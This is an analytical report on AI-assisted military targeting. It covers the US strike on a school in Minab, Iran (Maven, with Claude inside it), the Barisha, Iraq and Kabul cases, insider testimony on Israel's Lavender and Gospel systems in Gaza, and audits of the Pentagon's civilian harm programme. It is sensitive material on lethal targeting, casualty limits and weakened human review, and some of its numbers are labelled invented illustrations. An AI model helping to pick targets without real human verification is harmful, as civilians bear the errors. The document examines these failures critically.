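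Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US had hit the school, Bloomberg's sources said, but President Trump at first blamed Iran. The military opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who sent the command an initial report in April. By early July, military leaders had still not ordered the detailed review that the DIA usually does after a notable strike, according to CNN sources cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. One source said the DIA review could not run at the same time as the general's investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA review of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president. Meanwhile, planners who were still choosing targets in Iran had little access to what the investigators had learned.

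### What officials said about AI

In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. They thought it unlikely, and said the strike probably reflected a common human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign blamed the analysts who build target lists over many years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people, including public listings that mentioned the school.

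In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Maven was one of several preventable failures. Maven combined data from more than 150 sources, and some Central Command staff expected it to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Калинин's (2026) Russian-language summary in *Удар США по школе в Иране*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

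Both accounts can be true. The officials in March were mainly explaining where the wrong label came from, and those in September were explaining why nobody noticed it. The label almost certainly predates Maven, because the building was no longer part of the base by 2016 and the Army first tried the platform in 2020. But an officer who believes the software checks for old data has less reason to check personally, and relying on software for a check it does not make is also a human error.

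The role of Claude, the language model then inside Maven, is less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times describes a smaller role for Claude, saying it helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not create targets directly. A former senior defence official told the Post that, given decades of US planning for a war with Iran, it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. If it was, Maven may have "suggested" the building only by ranking an existing target in the order of attack.

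Palantir's reply is persuasive about the data, because the DIA and Central Command owned the entry and a software supplier cannot be expected to know what stands on a street in Minab. It is less persuasive about who should have looked for stale data. Palantir's own Collateral Concern Check is meant to compensate for outdated lists, though whether US staff had it switched on for Iran is not public. Users also had no formalised training in Maven at the time, so they could easily have misunderstood what it checked.

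CNN reported that warnings about old data were ignored, but the public accounts do not establish whether those warnings appeared in Maven itself or only in a separate database program. If they appeared in Maven, the software flagged the old data and officers overrode it, which would be a failure of command. If they appeared only in the database program, people working in Maven may never have seen them and may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was current. That would be a failure of design and training. It would also help to know how many targets carried the same warning, because a warning on one entry in a hundred stands out, but officers soon stop reading one that appears on half the list.

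AI may also have contributed by helping the military strike so many targets so quickly. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have been checked again because of the campaign's speed and scale. Still, leaders chose that speed, and a shortage of staff made it more dangerous. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early days, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people for the jobs. Central Command's civilian harm team had been reduced to one person by the time of the strike, and it had not checked the site beforehand.

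### Seven chances to catch the error

Staff had several chances to find the mistake between the building of the wall and the launch of the missiles.

| Chance | What reportedly happened | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Routine upkeep of the database | Analysts reviewed the building, but nobody corrected the entry | A comparison with pictures from before the wall |
| The 2019 note | It stayed in a separate tool | A link to the target database |
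| Warnings to re-verify | Senior officers ignored them | A block on old entries until somebody checks them |
| Optional vetting by other agencies | Unclear whether it took place | Compulsory vetting of targets planned in advance |
| Public maps and listings | Nobody acted on them | An automatic search, with a person to look at each mismatch |
| Review in the last day or two | The target stayed on the list | A fresh image and a reviewer who had not read the file |
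| Casualty estimate | Probably started from a military label | Very little, because the estimate depends on the label |

The 2019 note was the easiest chance to catch the error, and using it required no AI. An analyst had already done the difficult part by recognising that the site had changed. The military only had to copy that observation from one computer system to another. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one, so they may hold other notes of this kind.

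Acting on the warnings would have taken an analyst's time for each old entry. A commander can argue that a delay on the first day of a war gives the enemy a chance to move and fire its missiles. This argument is strong for a mobile launcher, but a strike on a fixed building could have waited a day or two. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Shanahan said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of the legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

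Albergotti's sources also said that people normally review the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so here. The comparison might also have missed the error, depending on which old image they used. According to the New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, so it would date from about 2019, after the wall and the play area had appeared. Comparing it with a 2026 image would have shown little change, except perhaps around the clinic. The software would have needed an image from about 2013, when the military label was still right, to reveal the error.

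A person who looked at the 2019 image without having read the file might have judged the building more accurately, since a play area and separate entrances would be unusual for a naval building. Someone who already believes a building is military has less reason to ask what the painted lines on the asphalt are for.

Searching public information might have been the best use of AI. The school had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. If such a search flagged one in twenty of 5,500 targets and each flag took ten minutes to examine, the 275 flags would take about 46 hours of work, which six analysts could finish in a day. An enemy could add false schools to public maps to protect its bases, but that would mostly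 waste analysts' time.

The casualty estimate was the check least likely to catch the error. As an analysis in the law journal Just Security points out, if the officers believed the building was an unoccupied military facility, they would have expected little danger to civilians, and the strike would have seemed proportionate. Preparing the estimate may still have given staff an accidental chance to notice the error. If they still followed something like the 2015 limits on the age of imagery in 2026, an analyst had a recent picture of the site open while measuring distances to neighbouring buildings. If the only picture was seven years old, staff were not following those limits.

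A cruise missile has no crew, so after the launch nobody could look at the building and correct the mistake. A pilot over Minab might have noticed parents at the gate.

### How combined data makes an old error look confirmed

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven merges its many sources into one "common operating picture" of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Several items in that picture may agree only because they come from the same source, as with copied entries in a no-strike list.

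In such a system, one old database entry can look like three independent pieces of evidence. Suppose an officer clicks on a building. The map shows a military symbol taken from the database. The target folder describes a naval facility because an analyst wrote it from the same entry. A language model's summary of recent reports includes the facility's name because the reports' writers had looked it up in the database.

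Suppose each source is wrong about one site in twenty. If three sources make their mistakes independently, all three will be wrong together at about one site in 8,000 (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20). If all three copy a single entry, they will be wrong together at one site in twenty. The officer's screen may look the same in both cases. Adding more copies does not make an error less likely, though it may make the officer more confident. A large number of data sources, such as Maven's 150, can therefore mislead people who do not know how many of them have information about a particular building.

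The system also cannot show a conflict with information it does not hold. The 2019 note contradicted the database, but Maven's users would not have seen this if Maven had no connection to the tool that contained the note. A partial remedy is to show the source and date of each label. For example, "Naval facility, entered 2012, no review since 2013" (the dates are invented) would give users a reason to check whether the label was still correct. Shanahan told the Post that supplying "current and accurate data" had been the biggest challenge since Maven's early days.

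People made the same kind of mistake before they had AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and poor methods to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade, and mistakenly gave the military the position of the Chinese embassy. The strike killed three Chinese citizens. According to the New York Times, the planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin". Maven may have made an unverified entry look more trustworthy at Minab, but the planners of the Belgrade strike trusted an ordinary file from another agency.

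### Barisha, Iraq and Kabul

Some strikes went wrong for reasons other than stale data. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. Most US cameras were pointed at the compound, but Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two of the labourers. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Project Maven, connects the detection with the labourers' vehicle. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so the evidence for AI's role comes from journalism, without an official finding to support it.

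If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a standard accuracy test would score it as correct. Somebody then mistook the men inside for a threat, which a vehicle detector cannot assess. Soldiers have good reason to want such a tool during a raid, since a vehicle full of gunmen could have killed them. But the tool also gave the commander a new potential target when there was little time to find out who was in the vehicle.

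The link between AI and a death in Iraq in 2024 is weaker. On the night of 2 February, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. A strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as the victim.

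Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, had told Bloomberg that computer vision helped to find targets for that night's operation. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second statement undermines the first, because the military cannot rule out the software's use if it cannot tell whether the software was used for this strike. This does not establish that AI was involved. Moore was speaking about the operation as a whole, and Airwars puts a question mark in its title.

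Even if Maven found the car, misidentification may not have caused al-Rawi's death. He appears to have been a bystander, so the car may have been a correctly identified target. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in deserts like that of western Iraq, but that does not mean it mislabelled this car. The most useful software in his case would have warned that a person was standing close to the target.

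The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is the clearest case of human misjudgement. The US was evacuating the city, and a suicide bomber had attacked the airport three days earlier. A drone crew followed a white car for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recounts that the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and that the US called it a "tragic mistake". The Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

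There is no public evidence that AI identified Ahmadi as a threat. Project Maven was already four years old, so some of its software may have been in use, but the official explanation doesn't depend on it. The crew had recent video and hours to watch it, apparently more than anyone had at Minab, but they had no reason to doubt their first idea. More detections or a faster display would have given them more of the same video to misread. An independent source, such as the aid organisation, could have helped if anybody had known to call it.

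The public record does not show software mistaking a civilian object for a military one in any of these four cases. That gives some support to officials who say people make the decisive errors. It also means a more accurate detector would probably not have saved the people who died. The staff at Minab needed a current database entry, and the commander at Barisha needed to know who was in the vehicle.

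### How errors happen, and how often

Investigations of single strikes are good at showing how an error gets past several people. A single case can also disprove a general claim. The Minab strike is a counterexample to the claim that human review prevents attacks on schools, because the school stayed on the target list through every stage of review.

Individual cases cannot show how often such errors happen or whether AI has made them rarer. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Almost any US strike in that war, whether mistaken or successful, would therefore be "AI-assisted", and too few were carried out without the software to provide a natural comparison.

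The known cases are also unrepresentative. They leave out mistakes that AI helped prevent, which makes AI look worse than it is. If Maven's data led an analyst to remove forty schools from the target list before the war, reporters would have no ruins to visit, and the Pentagon has not published a count of such removals. The known cases also leave out mistakes that were never discovered, which makes AI look better than it is. Minab became known partly because so many children died in one place and satellites had photographed it for years, but a mistaken attack on a remote farmhouse might kill a family of five who are still recorded as fighters.

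For stale data, at least, the military could measure the error rate without waiting for another disaster. Analysts who have not seen the old labels could check a random sample of entries from the target database against recent imagery and public records. If they checked 300 entries and found no civilian building marked as military, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 entries had this fault. A rate of 1 in 100 would still mean 55 wrong entries among the 5,500 targets that US forces hit in the first twelve days. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, the analysts would have to check about 3,000 entries and find no such errors.

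## Insider testimony on Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

The fullest account of how staff use targeting software on an ordinary shift comes from Israeli intelligence officers who took part in the war in Gaza, which began after the Palestinian armed group Hamas led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call spoke to seven current and former members of the intelligence services for *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023). The journalist Yuval Abraham then interviewed six officers for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). All of them spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

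### The three systems

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines large sets of data to suggest to an analyst which buildings and other structures may be linked to an armed group. Both sides agree on this. Israel's military, the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026), adds that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently and an authorised officer must approve the target.

Officials used to talk more freely about the software's output. In November 2023 a military statement said Gospel provided "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but its AI-based targeting division had produced 100 a day in 2021. The IDF now denies that its tools can "select or generate targets on their own". The denial and Kochavi's figures can both be true if he was counting suggestions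 that analysts had yet to check.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and then looked for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and staff chose the score above which a person became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, describes a similar machine without naming it. His examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

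The third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracks listed people and alerts an officer when one of them enters his family home. It is one of four digital tools that Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed. The IDF does not mention it in its public account.

The accounts differ most over Lavender. The IDF calls it a general-purpose database for cross-referencing intelligence, and told The Guardian that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He may have meant a tool other than Lavender, and he stressed that people made the decisions.

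### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff had to confirm the person's rank, find his address and establish when he was home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members, so the army turned to Lavender to find them.

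The army checked a sample of Lavender's results and, about two weeks into the war, let officers act on its list without examining the intelligence behind it. For a junior target, an officer confirmed only that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. If the expected bystander deaths were within a set limit, the air force could bomb the man's house once he was home. Three officers said the air force used only unguided bombs for these targets, to save more expensive ones.

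The best-known figures come from different numbers of people and refer to different steps.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people marked | Four of the six officers | The peak size of a list that changed with the threshold |
| 90 per cent accuracy | An unspecified number of officers | Links to Hamas among several hundred marked people |
| 20 seconds | One senior officer, "B." | The check that a junior target was male |
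| 15 or 20 bystander deaths | Two officers, one for each figure | The limit for a junior militant early in the war |
| More than 100 bystander deaths | Several officers | Approvals for strikes on particular battalion or brigade commanders |

Writers who repeat these figures often drop the qualifications. For example, a Lieber Institute post gives the number of Lavender's recommendations as "at least 37,000", whereas +972 reported "as many as 37,000". B.'s figure of 20 seconds covered only one step, and a separate casualty check followed it. Another officer said that a senior commander was worth an analyst's time, so the 20-second figure cannot be assumed to apply to every approval.

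B. said that most of Lavender's errors happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The check for junior targets, which was to listen for a male voice, would have missed these errors, though it would have spared a wife who had been given the phone.

### The military's reply

The IDF rejects this account. It says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that neither Gospel nor Lavender can be the sole basis for a decision. Intelligence officers identify targets, but an operational commander decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. The commander must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike, and IDF procedures do not permit approval by category. The military says it does not attack when the expected harm would be excessive.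 In its view, the tools make analysis more accurate and mistakes less likely.

The Israeli military also told The Guardian that it considers nearby civilians when choosing weapons, that aircraft computers make unguided bombs precise, and that a clear majority of its munitions are guided. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools. The officers agreed that Hamas does this. The military flatly denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people at home.

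Much of the IDF's reply describes what its rules require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if units neglected the rules or commanders waived them. The IDF also denies that software selects targets autonomously, but the officers did not allege this. They said a person approved every strike but had little time or encouragement to refuse.

The two accounts conflict more directly on casualty limits. One officer told +972 in 2023 that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. Another officer, "A.", said that staff applied the limit of 20 without special permission and that proportionality "did not exist" in practice. A limit does not have to replace individual judgement, since the former US casualty cut-off mainly determined who had to approve a strike.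 The assessment files from a sample of strikes would show which account is right, but the military has not published them.

### What 90 per cent accuracy would mean

Intelligence staff reportedly checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, which is a sensible way to measure what share of a list is correct. If 10 per cent of 37,000 entries were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. With a sample of 300, chance alone would leave a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. Because militants are a small share of Gaza's population, Lavender could have made 3,700 such errors and still classified 99.8 per cent of civilians correctly.

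The rate applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets they attacked "at a lower threshold". Suppose that 20,000 people were above the original threshold and 90 per cent of them were militants. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom 70 per cent were militants, the full list would contain 7,100 errors and be only 81 per cent accurate. Officers might still be quoting the original 90 per cent. (Apart from the 90 per cent, these figures are invented.)

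The result also depends on what the checkers counted as a militant. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The sample check reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas". If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have marked a police officer's entry as correct even if he was not a lawful target. Such an error would be in the software before any commander set a casualty limit. This gives some support to Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, whose analysis found that Lavender violates the law of war and whose interview is titled *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026).

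Even if a man was correctly listed, a strike could target the wrong person if someone else had the listed man's phone. If 90 per cent of the names were right and a hypothetical 90 per cent of the phones were still with their owners, only 81 per cent of strikes would be aimed at the right person. The officers did not say whether the sample check covered phones.

The length of Lavender's list does not by itself show that it included many civilians. Hamas's military wing had an estimated 25,000 to 30,000 members before the war, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), but Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 an Israeli intelligence database listed 47,653 people as active in the two groups' military wings, reportedly based on the groups' own documents. The army could compare those names with Lavender's 2023 list, which would be a much better test than the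 original sample if the documents are genuine and nobody added names to the database because Lavender had marked them.

### The same list under different limits

The number of civilians who die depends on the casualty limit as well as on the list. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 men, 10 per cent of them wrongly. Staff expect no bystander deaths at the homes of 100 of the men, 4 deaths at each of 300 homes, 10 at each of 400 and 18 at each of 200. (All these figures are invented, and the wrong entries are spread evenly.)

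| Limit per strike | Strikes allowed | Expected bystander deaths | Wrongly listed men killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 400 | 1,200 | 40 |
| 15 | 800 | 5,200 | 80 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 8,800 | 100 |

With a limit of 20, the strikes kill 8,900 civilians. A perfect list would spare 980 of them, namely the 100 wrongly listed men and the 880 people who die near them. Lowering the limit to 5 would spare 7,660 without changing the software.

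B. described something similar in practice. He said the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", because staff could not bomb a house when the whole family was in it. Commanders then raised the limit again.

A limit on civilian deaths applies only to the deaths that staff predict, and the officers disagreed about how accurate those predictions were. One told +972 in 2023, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." B. said that in the first week staff could not really tell whether people were at home. +972 also reported that software miscounted the people in each household and that the target was sometimes out when the bomb fell.

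The army also chose to attack men at home, which the software did not require. A system that detects when a man arrives could presumably also detect when he leaves. The officers said the army preferred homes because people were easier to find there. Hitting a man on the move takes closer surveillance and a more precise weapon, but it would often spare his children.

These permissive limits might have mattered less, however, if the software had not given the army so many names. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to carry out their intent. He cites a press account in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, two days into the war, why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November it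 had struck 15,000, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war. Officers from earlier wars said that the air force used to run out of worthwhile targets at 100 to 200 a day.

This is good evidence that a shortage of targets had once limited the bombing, but weaker evidence about Lavender, because the army approved Lavender's list for general use only after about two weeks of the war. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Lavender marks people, so it does not explain those strikes, though Gospel may have proposed some of them.

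The officers also contradict one another about how long the attacks on junior members lasted. E. said the army bombed them on a large scale only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. A. said the high limit was in force for most of his service. If E. is right, the attacks were ending around the time the army approved the list, and Lavender contributed to far fewer deaths than the headlines suggest.

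### The casualty database and later testimony

The database that names 47,653 militants also records which of them Israel believes it has killed. In 2025 +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that by May of that year it listed 7,330 certain deaths and 1,570 probable ones. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted about 53,000 dead in total:

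civilian share = 1 − (8,900 ÷ 53,000) ≈ 83%

"At least" in the headline is too strong. The magazine's sources said the true number of dead fighters was probably higher, because the database omits fighters nobody could name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The ministry may also have missed many deaths, which could raise the civilian share. But even if Israel had killed the 20,000 fighters its chief of staff claimed in January 2025, about 62 per cent of the 53,000 dead would have been civilians.

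The army confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures in its first reply to +972, but three weeks later it told The Guardian that they were incorrect, without giving alternative figures. The total death toll is now less disputed. According to Ben Daniel, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 in January 2026.

None of this isolates the effect of AI, because the totals include deaths from shelling, ground fighting and strikes on targets that people found without it. Figures from the first weeks, when the officers say the army relied on Lavender most, are too uncertain to help. By late November 2023, about 14,800 people had died. The army estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 militants, but a senior official implied that it had killed more than 10,000. On these figures, the civilian share could have been between 32 and 93 per cent.

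Data from 2025 suggest that civilians can make up a very high share of those killed even without Lavender. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, indicating that civilians were about 15 of every 16 people killed after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. The officers had said a year earlier that the army no longer mass-produced junior targets to bomb in their homes. If the army had not resumed that practice, something else was causing most of the civilian deaths in 2025.

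More testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and hid their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation. They had already published some of the testimonies in earlier reports, so not all 24 witnesses are new. One officer described hearing families talk, pray and watch television before he cleared the strikes that would kill them.

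The film also includes a claim that commanders accepted up to 500 civilian deaths to kill one high-profile target. According to Manning's *A genocide from the inside* (2026), Israel disputes that figure and issued a 10-page rebuttal of the film. i24NEWS reported that the military contested the allegations again when The Guardian put the film online in December (*IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch*, 2026).

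No official inquiry appears to have published a check of Lavender's list or of the time officers spent on it. A UN commission has described Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide, but that finding concerns the whole campaign and does not show how well the software worked. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch sent the Israeli military detailed questions about its digital tools, but had received no answer when it published *Gaza* later that year.

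### How much weight the testimony can bear

The officers described conduct that testing the software would not reveal. One said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. B. said that superiors shouted at staff to bring more targets. Some of those who confirmed the procedure also defended it. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer thought it wrong to spend time verifying a junior militant in wartime. Their support makes the account more credible, because they had no obvious reason to invent a practice they defended.

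The testimony also has some outside support. UN figures show that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, came from 1,340 families. These figures fit the claim that the army bombed many homes, but do not show how it chose them. An analyst who had at first seen only a limited role for Gospel wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the later reports had challenged many assumptions. The paper concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

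Six officers are too few to represent a whole army, and people who talk to a journalist may differ from those who stay silent. Abraham shared their accounts with The Guardian before publication, so the two outlets' reports are not independent confirmation of each other. Outsiders cannot match the officers to particular units or strikes. Abraham and Szor say their film focuses on orders and patterns and leaves out departures from them, so it cannot show how often officers refused a strike or checked a name properly.

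The casualty figures do not apply to US forces. Under the old US cut-off, Peter Gersten had to ask his superior before using a limit of 15. An international law expert at the State Department told The Guardian they had "never remotely heard of" accepting 15 civilian deaths for one fighter, especially a junior one. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, said 15 deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but a military cannot fix a number in advance for a whole class of targets. The software also differs. Maven mainly labels objects and organises information, and no public account describes it rating a whole population.

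The rules on human review are more alike, since both militaries require people to verify a target and a commander to approve the strike. If the Israeli officers are right, a unit under pressure can reduce verification to a few seconds of listening and still meet the requirement for human approval. Admiral Cooper's assurance that people make the final decisions in Iran therefore does not show how carefully they review the targets.

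Either military could find out whether its analysts catch the software's errors by counting how often they reject its suggestions. If 100 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong and analysts reject only 20, they approve at least 80 wrong ones, however long they spend on each suggestion.

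## Audits of the US civilian harm programme and its allied counterparts

The time a person can spend reviewing a target depends partly on how many reviewers are available. In 2022 the US Department of Defense began creating jobs for specialists in reducing harm to civilians. In 2025, while its use of AI in targeting was growing, it lost or reassigned most of these specialists. The department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), has since examined how much of the programme was ever in place.

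### What the 2022 action plan set up

Congress ordered the Defense Department in 2018 to write a policy on civilian casualties. Work on it began under the first Trump administration, as the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) notes, and the department issued it as a formal instruction in December 2023. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, released in August 2022, set out the practical steps in 133 actions under 11 objectives, with a deadline of September 2025.

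Under the plan, regional commands hired staff to map the civilian environment. Such a map might show that a power station also runs the pumps for a hospital's water. An analyst who has studied one town for weeks may already know this, but few staff will know the neighbourhoods when software helps them get through hundreds of targets a day. Because of the plan, the department also made the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for producing this kind of analysis, but the inspector general found that the commands' own intelligence products still did not include it.

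The plan called for red teams to help prevent misidentification by challenging the assumptions behind proposed strikes. Central Command included red team and civilian environment analysts in its targeting for Operation Poseidon Archer, its earlier campaign against the Houthis, according to the Department of Defense's annual report on the Center. A red team is more useful when software is usually right, because other staff then have little reason to doubt it.

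The plan also told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms staff use for levels of certainty. This matters more with AI, since a screen may show a score of 90 per cent while an analyst's note says "likely". The Joint Staff put standard terms into its doctrine. The inspector general objected that doctrine is only advice, and that the Joint Staff had not set the level of confidence required for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had not asked it to set one. That seems to be right about the plan's wording, but two commands could still see the same score and disagree about whether it is high enough to attack.

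After a strike, civilian harm assessment cells were to examine allegations, and a shared database was to store the results in one format. If three commands each hit a school because of the same fault in their data, each might treat its own case as an isolated accident, but someone searching the database could see the pattern. Finding such faults becomes more urgent as the pace of strikes increases. If staff take 30 days to discover a fault, a force that strikes once a week will have made about four strikes by then, while one operating at the rate of the Iran campaign will have hit about 10,000 targets.

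The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supports this work with training, research and expert advice, so that each command does not have to maintain every skill itself. Congress made the Center a legal requirement. In fiscal year 2025, it trained 212 people and wrote ten guidance notes, according to the annual report.

### What the inspector general found

The inspector general published the evaluation on 13 May 2026. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, although an appendix lists six as mostly completed and five as partly completed. By the end of September, the department had not fully completed any of them.

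The grade "mostly complete" was generous. An action received it if more than half of the commands and offices assigned to it had finished or expected to finish by the final deadline. An objective received it if more than half of its actions were complete or mostly complete. Suppose an objective has ten actions, and ten commands must each carry out all ten. If six commands expect to finish the same six actions on time, the objective is "mostly complete" even though nobody has finished anything yet and only 36 of the 100 tasks are on schedule.

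The database was part of an objective graded "mostly complete". The Army had finished three of five planned test versions and expected to have the system in use by 1 October 2025. But user tests showed it was still unusable, with significant problems in its interfaces and data management. The Army then stopped funding it, so nobody knows whether its developers would have fixed the problems in time.

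Some of the delays came before the cuts. At least 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people. The committee in charge did not decide which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, after the final year had begun. Even then, some entries named only "combatant commands", which was no clearer than the original plan. The Joint Staff disputed much of this and said the objective of setting up the committee, at least, was complete. The inspector general could not check some of the evidence because officials refused to let evaluators attend a committee meeting or open the progress-tracking tool.

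In February 2025 the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Center. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the 2023 instruction. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department had acted as if he had. The committee had stopped meeting, the Army had halted its work on civilian harm, and by March 2025 one command had given up most of its civilian harm staff and duties.

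The inspector general warned that, as a result, the department "may not comply" with its 2023 instruction, which it wrote to meet a requirement in federal law. He recommended a plan for complying with both that law and the one that established the Center. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said the plan was unnecessary. He said the department complied with the first law because it had named a senior official to take charge of the policy, and with the second because the Center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the laws also list what the official and the Center must do.

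Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, by a CIVIC employee, describes the evaluation as finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law, which is a stronger claim than "may not comply". The case that it is breaking the law is clearest for the database. The law requires the Center to hold a database of casualty information, according to PolicyRisk's *Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (last updated September 2026). When the database project ended, the Center began looking for a substitute among the department's existing systems.

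### Staff and money

The Center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. The Army moved what remained into its policy offices, which one official called streamlining and another "strategic sidelining", according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). The wider figures come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to ProPublica for an article that Defense One also published as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

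| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 people | About two dozen, some part-time |
| The Center | About 40 | 9, later 7 |
| Central Command's team | About 10, or 16 in ProPublica's account | 1 |
| Yearly funding | About $80 million | $11.6 million for 2026 |

The last figure is the amount Congress provided, according to information CIVIC obtained. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the department spent the money on this work, and that its 2027 budget request appears to contain nothing for it.

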